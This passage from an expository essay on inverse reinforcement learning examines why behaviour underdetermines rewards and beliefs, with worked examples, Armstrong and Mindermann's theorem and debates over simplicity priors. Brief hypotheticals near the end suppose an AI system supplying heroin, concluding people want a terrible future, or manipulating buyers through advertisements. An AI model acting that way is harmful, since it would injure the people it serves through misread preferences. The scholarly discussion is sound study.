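The most common remedy in economics is an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. Kang's proof that this is enough can be followed in the manager's case. Suppose the observer knows that a replacement costs $2,000. Working in thousands of dollars, the softmax rule says that the value of replacing a sound engine is $V(\text{sound}) + \log 0.1$. It must also equal the cost plus the discounted value of having a sound engine next month:

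$$V(\text{sound}) + \log 0.1 = -2 + 0.9\, V(\text{sound}).$$

This gives 3.026 for a sound engine, and the same step gives 1.416 for a worn one. The observer then uses the choice probabilities to find the value of keeping each engine, and subtracts the part that comes from future payoffs to get the first row of the table.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it can accommodate any observed policy. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly but may give wrong predictions. Both are right, and the manager's case shows when a wrong anchor matters. If replacements really cost $3,000 in both states, the observer's error would add a constant to every reward and her predictions would still be correct. But if a worn engine costs $2,500 to replace and a sound one $2,000, the manager will replace 13% of worn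 engines after the night crew arrives, not the 19% the observer predicts.

Good anchors come from knowing the setting. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction online and can stop at any episode. The researchers set the reward for leaving to zero, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of the next.

Observing the agent in a second environment can substitute for an anchor. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies identify the reward up to a constant if the agent has the same reward function in both environments and the transition probabilities differ enough. They differ enough exactly when no shaping of the reward, other than adding a constant, leaves both policies unchanged. The night crew changes the transition probabilities enough to meet this condition. The manager's choices after the crew arrives show the immediate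 rewards of keeping and replacing, and his earlier choices show how much more he values a sound engine than a worn one.

A pair of environments fails the test if the manager's decisions don't affect the state of the engine in either one. Adding $500 to both of his rewards when the engine is worn would then not change what he does in either environment, though it could in a third where he had some control over the engine's state. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

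Amin and Singh let the experimenter design the environments. Their method first finds the best state by pairing off the candidates and letting the agent stay or move to the other state in the pair, which halves the number of candidates each time. It finds the worst state in the same way. In every remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Ramsey similarly used a fair coin to measure utilities. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so about 21 environments would be enough to place 100 states on a scale from 0 to 1 with an error below 0.01.

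Few experimenters have so much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square $x$ may or may not also value square $y$ on the way. If the walls put $y$ 4 steps away and $x$ 11 steps away, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 goes to $y$ instead, then $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of what $x$ is worth. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. The method also requires the agent to understand each new maze, since its choices would otherwise reflect mistakes about the walls.

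Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward, for instance by assuming it depends only on the state and not on the action. This sometimes identifies the reward up to a constant. It does not if day and night strictly alternate, because adding an amount to every daytime reward and subtracting a slightly larger amount from every nighttime reward never affects a choice. The restriction may also be false. If the depot manager cared only about the engine's condition, the fact that he replaces half the worn engines would mean that sound and worn engines were worth the same to him, and he would replace half the sound ones too. He replaces only 10% of the sound ones, so no reward that depends only on the state fits his choices.

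When the restriction holds, the reward can carry over to a new environment. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, a program trained to imitate demonstrations failed completely, but a program that had learned a reward separately from a shaping term developed a new way to crawl. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under several conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the result of each action is certain.

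All these remedies assume that the agent discounts the future exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Many psychologists think hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight such as $1/(1+t)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). Beforehand, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ to her, so she buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that when agents discount in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour does not generally reveal enough about the reward to work out which policy would be best for them.

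### Decisions with known odds

Laidlaw and Russell prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that an agent's preferences can be easier to infer when it is uncertain of the results of its actions than when it is certain. They consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose she assigns a loss of $c$ to an unnecessary treatment and a loss of $1-c$ to a missed heart attack. She minimises her expected loss by treating every patient whose chance of a heart attack is at least $c$.

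If she treats a patient with a 12% chance of a heart attack but not one with an 8% chance, her $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12, so she considers a missed heart attack about 7 to 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, she would treat the sick and send the healthy home whatever her $c$ was, and the observer would learn nothing about $c$.

The number of decisions the observer needs depends on how many patients fall near the doctor's threshold. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, she needs ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows what the doctor ignores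 can estimate $c$ about as easily as before, but one who doesn't needs more data and a further technical assumption.

However, the doctor and the observer must both know the true probabilities. A doctor who starts treating when the true chance reaches 10% may have a $c$ of 0.1 and accurate beliefs. Or she may have a $c$ of 0.2 and believe that these patients are twice as likely to be having a heart attack as they really are. Uncertainty about the outcome helps the observer only when the odds are known, as in the card game with labelled decks, where players know the odds but not the next card.

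### A reward for every belief

The same ambiguity arises in sequences of choices, where it takes an exact form. For a softmax agent, $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ in full and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that, for given transition probabilities, the observer can put any function $V$ into this formula and obtain a reward that reproduces the policy. Adding the discounted future value to both sides gives the action values $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one, the state's value is $V(s)$, as required, and the softmax rule returns the observed policy.

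This argument works whether or not $p$ is true. The agent acts on the probabilities it believes, so an observer who doesn't know them can assume any belief, however strange, and find a reward that makes the observed behaviour rational. A change in beliefs can therefore offset a change in rewards without affecting any action, just as it could offset a change in state-dependent utility in the previous section without affecting any bet.

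Knowing that a replacement costs $2,000 is no longer enough to determine the manager's rewards if the observer doesn't know what chance $q$ the manager gives a sound engine of wearing out in a month. The observer can infer only that the manager's monthly reward for keeping a sound engine is $197 + 1{,}448q$ dollars. The more quickly the manager thinks engines wear out, the less he expects to gain in future from keeping one, so he must be earning more from it now.

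| Believed chance of wear | Reward for keeping a sound engine | Replaces sound / worn engines | After learning that the chance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $342 | 10% / 50% | 10% / 50% |
| 0.3 | $632 | 10% / 50% | 8% / 59% |
| 0.5 | $921 | 10% / 50% | 6% / 66% |

The three managers behave identically until they are told the true rate of wear. Those who expected more wear then learn that a new engine will last longer than they thought, so they replace worn engines more often. The observer's welfare calculation also fails. For the first manager, replacing engines only when they are worn is worth $2,299 more than never replacing them. For the third, at the true rate of wear, the difference is $4,565.

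Rawat and Rust show the scale of the problem by counting unknowns. A policy for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities. Against these they set

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

unknowns, which are the discount factor, the rewards and the believed transition probabilities. The manager has two states and two actions, so the observer has 2 numbers from which to infer 11: one discount factor, two rewards and eight probabilities.

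The number of unknowns depends on what one counts. The probabilities of finding the engine sound or worn after a given action must sum to one, so only four of the eight are free, which reduces the unknowns to 7. But the formula counts only two of the four rewards, which assumes that an anchor has fixed the other two. Without an anchor, there are 9 unknowns. However one counts, the gap between unknowns and observed probabilities widens quickly in larger problems because the number of beliefs grows with the square of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the formula gives 431 unknowns against 30 observed probabilities.

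Restricting rewards to money reduces the ambiguity. In the card game, under the general formula, a player can enjoy choosing deck B for its own sake. Someone who values money at face value but thinks that nine in ten of B's cards carry the penalty would expect to lose $1,025 a card. She would still choose B over D 78% of the time if picking from it gave her $1,062.50 worth of pleasure. This explanation is ruled out if only the money counts. For a player who is right about deck D, the remaining explanations are the combinations of belief and loss weight on the line through Players 1 and 2. If she also values every dollar equally, only Player 1's belief fits.

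### Rational expectations and known rewards

Economists usually address this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs by counting how often each outcome follows each action, and use an anchor or a second environment to identify the reward. The assumption is plausible for a depot manager who has watched hundreds of engines wear out, but much less so for someone facing a new situation or one that gives little feedback.

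Assuming rational expectations in the Iowa Gambling Task would rule out ignorance as an explanation for a player's choices. An observer who assumed that Player 1's beliefs were correct would have to explain her choices by her preferences. The observer would conclude that she gives losses as little weight as Player 2 does, when in fact she had misjudged the odds. No player could have correct beliefs about the decks at the start. A player's beliefs also change as she plays, so a full model would have to treat them as part of her state, which adds more unknowns.

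The other usual solution is to treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues' 2025 study of professional tennis players' serves. The state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer from the serves how players thought each direction affected their chances of winning. They also had to restrict the form of these beliefs, because even with a known reward there can be more beliefs to infer than observed probabilities.

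The depot manager's case works the same way. If his accounts show that a sound engine earns him $632 a month, and his only unknown belief is the chance of wear, he must put that chance at 0.3. But the accounts record only money, and he may also care about avoiding complaints from drivers. A tennis player may avoid a tiring serve to save energy for later games, and the observer would conclude that she underestimates how well the serve works.

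In the card game, treating the reward as known would mean assuming that players value every dollar equally. The observer would then be right about Player 1 but would wrongly conclude that Player 2, who knows the true odds, shares Player 1's mistaken belief. An adviser who relied on her analysis would tell Player 2 the odds and expect him to switch decks, but he would keep choosing deck B.

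## Why no reward can be ruled out when rationality is unknown

The previous section assumed that the depot manager and the card players acted sensibly on their beliefs about the odds, apart from random error, even if those beliefs were wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and ask what an observer can learn about a person's reward function without knowing how well the person pursues it. They prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations would not solve the problem, though this argument rests on a conjecture.

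### Planners and rewards

Their setting is a Markov decision process in which the observer knows everything except the reward function. She considers every reward function that gives each state and action a value between −1 and 1. The person follows a policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann leave out randomness for convenience and note that a state can include the whole history if the person's actions depend on it.

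A planner is a function $p$ that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It contains everything that shapes the person's behaviour apart from what she wants, including her beliefs, her biases and how far ahead she thinks. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy when

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

A planner has to return a policy for every possible reward function, including those the person doesn't have. For instance, a full description of Player 1's planner would include what she would do if she wanted to lose money. Her behaviour shows only what her planner returns for her own reward function, and the observer doesn't know which function that is.

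The theorem follows almost at once.

- **Theorem.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.
- **Proof.** Let $p$ return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. They add a second half, which is true by definition: if a planner can produce a policy, some reward function leads it to do so. An observer who has settled on a planner can therefore find a reward that fits the observed behaviour, unless that planner could never have produced it.

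Suppose a player chooses once between decks B and D, and she prefers B, prefers D or is indifferent. A planner assigns a choice to each of these three attitudes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 planner-reward pairs. If she chooses B, the observer can discard 12 pairs, leaving four in which she prefers B, four in which she prefers D and four in which she is indifferent. An observer who initially thought all eight planners equally likely, whatever the player wanted, would have learned nothing about her preferences.

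Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with probabilities. To update her opinion about $R$, the observer needs the chance of seeing the policy if $R$ were the reward,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and she cannot calculate it without $P(p)$, her prior opinion about which planners are likely.

At least four planner-reward pairs fit a player who draws from deck B every time. The reward values need scaling down to lie between −1 and 1, which does not affect the fit.

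| The player | Value of B and D | How the player plans | Better deck for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and fond of risk | 50.7 and 38.2 | Knows the odds and picks the best deck | B |
| Neutral but misinformed | −25 and 25 | Thinks B's penalty is half as common as it is, and picks the deck that seems best | D |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 and 0 | Follows a fixed habit of drawing from B | Either |
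| Hates deck B | −1 and 0 | Knows the odds and picks the worst deck every time | D |

The first two rows are Player 2 and Player 1 without their random errors. The other two seem absurd because we know people in general aren't like that, but the record of cards contains no evidence against either of them. The player who hates deck B gets it as reliably as a sensible player gets the deck she likes.

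### Knowing everything the person would do

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict every action, so more observation cannot help. The person's answers to questions are also actions, and a planner can produce false or confused answers as easily as bad choices of deck.

A second environment does not help here, although it helped to identify the reward of an agent with a known planner. The observer can treat all the environments as parts of one large environment, in which each state records where the person is. The person's behaviour across all of them is then a single policy, so the theorem applies to it.

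Telling players the odds distinguished Player 1 from Player 2 only because both acted sensibly on their beliefs. Suppose a player gives up deck B as soon as she hears the odds. She may have wanted profit and misjudged the deck. But she may instead have no preferences and draw from B out of habit until somebody mentions the odds. Or she may want to lose money but always pick the deck she thinks will lose least, and have misjudged B in the same way as Player 1.

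Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a similar problem "the easy goal inference problem". It assumes unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only compared with the real one, where data and computing power are limited, and Christiano considers even the easy version wide open.

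He thinks we can solve the problem in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts this would work for designing a city or running a company. He is also unsure what a "perfect" human would do. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values.

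### The cost of acting without knowing

An observer acting on the person's behalf may be unable to find a policy that does fairly well whatever the person wants. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved such a limit for a robot with a faulty reward signal. Their robot gets its highest reward readings when it stands in the shower. If those readings are wrong, it should do something else, such as baking cakes. But the cake readings might be the wrong ones, and the robot cannot tell which are faulty without further information.

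Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour, which they treat as a distorted signal of what the person wants. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Let $V_R^{\pi}$ be the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns under reward $R$, and let $M_R$ and $m_R$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Reversing the reward turns the worst policy into the best, so the two regrets are

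$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = M_R - V_R^{\pi}, \qquad \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V_R^{\pi} - m_R.$$

Their sum is $M_R - m_R$, whatever the policy. At least one of them must therefore be half of $M_R - m_R$ or more, and $M_R - m_R$ is the most that anyone could lose under $R$. Choosing the reward for which this is largest gives

$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

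Suppose an adviser must pick a deck for a client without knowing whether the client wants to make money or lose it. Deck D earns an average of $50 a card more than deck B. If the adviser picks D, his regret is zero if the client wants to make money and $50 a card if the client wants to lose it. Picking B reverses these figures. He can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an average regret of $25 a card in either case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which has any value. An agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate between them, losing half the attainable value.

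This bound is for the worst case, so it does not depend on how likely each reward is. An adviser who thought that only one client in a million wanted to lose money would choose deck D and have an average regret of $0.00005 a card. The theorem is therefore most worrying for an observer who has no reason to think some rewards are more likely than others.

In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that its regret result was essentially the one Everitt and colleagues had proved, with the planner in place of the faulty signal. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their claim about simplicity more, since it was new.

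### Letting the simplest explanation win

Scientists usually favour the simpler of the theories that fit their data. This principle, known as Occam's razor, might seem to rule out the theory that the player hates deck B and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given language that outputs a description of the object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce them. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely.

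They then construct three pairs that fit any policy $\pi$ and that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for the action that $\pi$ picks, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the action that $\pi$ picks, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

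The first pair describes someone who wants nothing. The second describes someone who always wants to do exactly what she is doing, so she never makes a mistake. The third describes someone who hates everything she does and always does the worst thing available.

All three are cheap to describe. Write $K$ for complexity in bits. Any compatible pair generates the policy once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Going the other way, a short piece of code turns a program for the policy into any of the three pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a check on whether an action matches the policy and a loop that finds the highest value. If the two additions cost at most $a$ and $b$ bits, then

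$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + a, \qquad K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + b.$$

Together these mean that each degenerate pair is at most $a + b$ bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The pairs can compute the person's behaviour rather than store it as a long list of habits. For example, if the shortest way to generate the policy is to simulate someone who wants money and misjudges odds, the indifferent planner can run that simulation and copy its actions, while the reward remains zero.

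The other construction reverses both parts of a pair. Let $-p$ be the planner that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so the reversed pair fits whenever the original does, and its description differs by two minus signs. If the original describes a shy man who wants company, the reversed pair describes a man who wants to be alone but plans as a shy man would if he wanted company. Simplicity gives us no reason to expect that the sensible version will be the shorter of the two, since a program that searches for the largest value is about as long as one that searches for the smallest.

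### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove and what they conjecture

These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair would need a very long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict their claims to languages in which switching adds at most $c$ bits, and call a language reasonable if $c$ seems intuitively low enough. With this definition, the proofs take only a few lines. It is still an open question which languages count as reasonable in general.

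They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give mostly qualitative support rather than a proof, because an exact definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem.

Proving that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity doesn't show that a simplicity prior would favour them, so the argument still depends on the conjecture. Suppose the sensible pair were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were 300 bits longer. That difference is tiny compared with a policy of many millions of bits, but the prior would still favour the sensible pair by $2^{300}$ to 1. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related concern about the submitted version, that the constants could be large enough to make the proven ranking unimpressive. The reviewer also questioned the assumption that human biases remain complex even when the policy is known, but found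 the reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that human irrationality is intricate. In one well-known experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits influenced how much they then offered for goods. A full planner must specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But this detail affects behaviour, so the policy contains it too. The argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy.

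The second argument is that the sensible pair contains information the policy lacks, namely how far each choice falls short of the best one. In the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is the same everywhere. Armstrong later made this point the centre of a shorter version, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. However, extra information does not always mean extra complexity. The shortest program that prints the first million square numbers contains a method for finding them, perhaps multiplying each number by itself or adding successive odd numbers. You can't tell from the list which method the program uses, yet the program's length is by definition the list's complexity. The argument works only if no short program could recover the biases from the policy.

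Disagreement among people is some evidence that no such program exists. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Other researchers found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If observers of the same behaviour disagree about what counts as a mistake, the behaviour alone may not show who is right. People may disagree only in hard cases, though, since presumably nobody in either country would say that the card player hates deck B and always chooses what he hates.

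Their third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and have not found one. This is weaker evidence, because nobody has found a short program that generates human behaviour either, and the conjecture is about the difference in length between the two.

Counting running time as well as length does not obviously help. The greedy planner has to check every action, so with four decks it runs the policy four times. A measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time would give it only two extra bits, and the indifferent planner, which runs the policy once, would get none. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner does not help either, because the zero reward is as simple as possible and the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude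 all three pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

### Building the answer into the prior

The theorem doesn't prevent an observer from choosing a language or a prior that favours sensible pairs, and such a prior may well be the best solution. But she would first have to know which pairs were sensible. The normative assumption would then be in the prior, where it might be harder to notice.

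It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond Kolmogorov complexity. Machine learning researchers penalise complicated models in many other ways, which they call regularisation. Armstrong said in a 2020 talk that regularisation is insufficient for inverse reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah, introducing an earlier post by Armstrong, wrote more cautiously that the proof is suggestive but does not clearly generalise to other kinds of regularisation.

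A commenter on that post, Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, raised a more practical objection. He described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife, and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that we can discard any reward function under which he wanted to stab himself, and that a few more obvious tests like this might be enough. Armstrong replied that a handful of facts, such as that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, would eliminate the degenerate pairs. But he thought a great many wrong rewards would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing the right reward by hand.

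The commenter answered that one test can exclude a large class of harmful rewards, not just one. Both agreed that the observer must make some assumptions, but they disagreed about how many. The theorem cannot settle that, because it covers only an observer who makes none. Another commenter warned that even a mild assumption can go wrong. For example, an AI system might assume that people serve their own values better than they would by acting at random. If human actions were in fact making a terrible future more likely, the system might conclude that people wanted that future.

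### Looking inside the head

The theorem covers what an observer can learn from a policy, but brains and computer programs also have internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which observing these would help. Alice has a full house at poker, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That's unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens.

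The two explanations give her opposite rewards in this hand. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above a half, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called because it was below a half. But we would need to know which part of the program represented that chance, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

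Armstrong expands on this difficulty in *Learning human preferences*. A diagram of an agent could show observations feeding into two modules, one for beliefs and one for preferences, which both feed into a third that selects actions. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" would leave the diagram's shape unchanged. Armstrong suggests ruling out such swaps by using what we know about beliefs and preferences, for example that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs.

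Sometimes the labels remain in doubt even when the program is very simple. In Armstrong's earlier post, an agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. That is the whole program, but it has at least three interpretations:

- The agent wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery.
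- It wants to press the second button, and the switch frees it from a constraint, like an annoying social obligation.
- The switch changes which button it enjoys pressing.

The example may exaggerate the difficulty, because the agent is so simple that we have little reason to say it wants anything. At Armstrong's talk, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that our ordinary notion of preference is richer than "anything inside your head that affects your decisions". Armstrong agreed that researchers need a richer notion, and said that his assumptions about the diagram had ruled out many possibilities but not nearly enough.

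*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2025) cites a range of neuroscientific studies that explain motivation as the brain calculating expected value in a common currency. If the brain does contain such a quantity, and it rises when the card player thinks about deck B, the claim that he hates deck B becomes much harder to defend. A researcher would still have to decide whether this quantity represents what the player values, since it might also rise when a smoker who wants to quit sees a cigarette.

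### How people read one another

People judge what others want every day. Their judgments largely agree and, as far as anyone can tell, are often correct. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the cousin. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people's success at this needs an explanation.

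Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong describes these assumptions as a product of evolution. He thinks we understand other people by using our own minds as a model, which works because their minds resemble ours. It works badly on other things, as when people explained storms by Thor's anger. That explanation seems simple to us, but it would be much more complex than electromagnetism to an observer without our instincts.

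This answer fits the pattern of our mistakes, since people read each other well mostly within groups of similar people, as one commenter on Armstrong's earlier post observed. But it does not show that the shared assumptions are true. If everyone made the same error about what people want, they would agree just as readily, and by the theorem they could predict behaviour just as well.

De Font-Reaulx suggests that the assumptions may be fairly simple. He argues that people want most things as a means to something more basic, so an observer who knows a few of a person's basic values and the person's beliefs can work out many of their other values. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu, and the cousin wants a bedroom without scorpions because he wants to stay healthy. If this is right, human values are less complicated than they look, and an observer can predict wishes a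 person has never had a chance to act on.

De Font-Reaulx's method still needs prior information. When a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx would decide between these using a fact such as that Ben hates anchovies. But an observer who had learned this only from Ben's past behaviour would have to assume something about how he plans, because the same behaviour is consistent with Ben loving anchovies and always avoiding them because he plans badly.

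We might escape this regress by relying on what people know about themselves. Each of us seems to know that pain is unpleasant without inferring it from our own behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that self-knowledge is enough, since the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and most people are partly blind to their own biases. Those findings give good reason to distrust fine judgements, but less reason to doubt that the card player knows whether he hates deck B.

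### When prediction is enough

Someone who only wants to forecast which deck a player will choose can use any compatible planner-reward pair, because they all predict the same behavior. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares such pairs to general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, and an engineer could use either one to calculate an orbit.

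The difference matters once someone acts on the inferred reward. A commenter on that post gave the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. An AI system might infer that the coffee is a mistake and help the person drink less. Or it might infer, because people who try heroin seek more of it, that the mistake is never having tried it, and supply some. Both theories can predict the person's present behaviour perfectly.

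Christiano thinks this limits what better prediction can achieve. A perfect model of a person would let a machine imitate her, mistakes included, but not outperform her. To improve on her decisions, the machine also needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are errors, so Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Such models are usually trained by rewarding accurate predictions, which doesn't determine which behaviour to count as an error.

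A machine that can influence people may also mistake the behaviour it causes for evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. The system could instead interpret the purchases as behaviour that goes against the person's real reward. They use this second interpretation to define manipulation. An action overrides a person's reward when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that reward badly. To apply this definition, the system must already have the right planner-reward pair. Under the pair in which people always choose what they want, no advertisement would count as manipulation.

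### Is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of a problem usually traced to David Hume, that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be. In their version, the person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought".

The logic is similar in that the conclusion contains something absent from the premises, so the observer needs a further premise to connect them. But a statement about what someone wants isn't obviously a statement about what ought to happen. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts. On that view, Player 1's wish for profit is as much a fact about her as her belief that penalties are rare, and an observer who works out either from her choices is inferring one kind of fact from another. Scientists often do this when the evidence fits several theories, and people don't usually regard it as deriving an ought.

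When an observer calls a choice a mistake, she means that the person should have chosen differently, given what he wanted. To separate the reward from the planner, she has to decide which choices to count as mistakes, and that requires a standard of rationality that she can't get from his behaviour.

Armstrong later took a position that also brings the reward closer to Hume's ought. In his post on stances, he argues that "this agent has these preferences" is not a fact about the world but an interpretation we adopt for some purpose. A commenter, Veedrac, objected that some things are in fact hotter than others, whether we represent temperature by numbers that rise or fall with heat, and that liking something is a real state of mind. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in us, but that it is enough for us to have them by our own subjective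 standards.

Veedrac's objection seems right about simple cases such as pain, where the feeling exists whether or not anyone interprets it. Armstrong's view is more plausible for someone whose wishes conflict, such as a smoker who wants both to smoke and to quit. But his view is in some tension with the original paper, which says the observer cannot pick out the "true decomposition" of a policy, because if preferences are only interpretations, no true decomposition exists.

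Even an observer who knew every psychological fact would still have to decide what she ought to do. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that it will hardly affect his health. An AI system that knew what he wants and what he believes would still have to choose between helping him get what he wants now and what he would want if he knew the risks.

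## What a wrong assumption about rationality costs

An observer cannot tell from behaviour how rational a person is, so they have to assume a behavioural model. No simple model is exactly right, and how much harm a wrong one does depends on how it is wrong.

Player 1 underestimated deck B's penalties, while Player 2 knew the odds but gave losses little weight. An adviser who took over Player 1's game and assumed that everyone knows the odds would conclude that she is fond of risk and draw every card from B. She only wants money, and B loses her an average of $25 a card when D would make her $25, so the mistake costs her $50 a card. An adviser who took over Player 2's game and assumed that everyone is neutral to risk would conclude that he is misinformed and move him to D, which is worth 12.5 a card less to him than B.

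Player 1 would have done better with no adviser. On her own, she takes 22% of her cards from D through random error, so she loses only about $14 a card. The first adviser eliminates these errors, which were helping her.

Suppose an adviser cannot inform his clients and has to treat everyone who favours B the same way. If a dollar won counts equally for both kinds of player, moving them all to D does less harm whenever more than one in five resembles Player 1. But he can't learn that proportion by watching them play, since both advisers' models predict the 78% rate perfectly.

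### Harmless mistakes

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an observer with the wrong model will still learn an acceptable reward. A person with the true reward $R^*$ produces a policy by some process $g$, which the observer takes to be $f$. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if $R_h$ is always close enough to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate also require that $f$ would give an acceptable answer if it were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under $f$.

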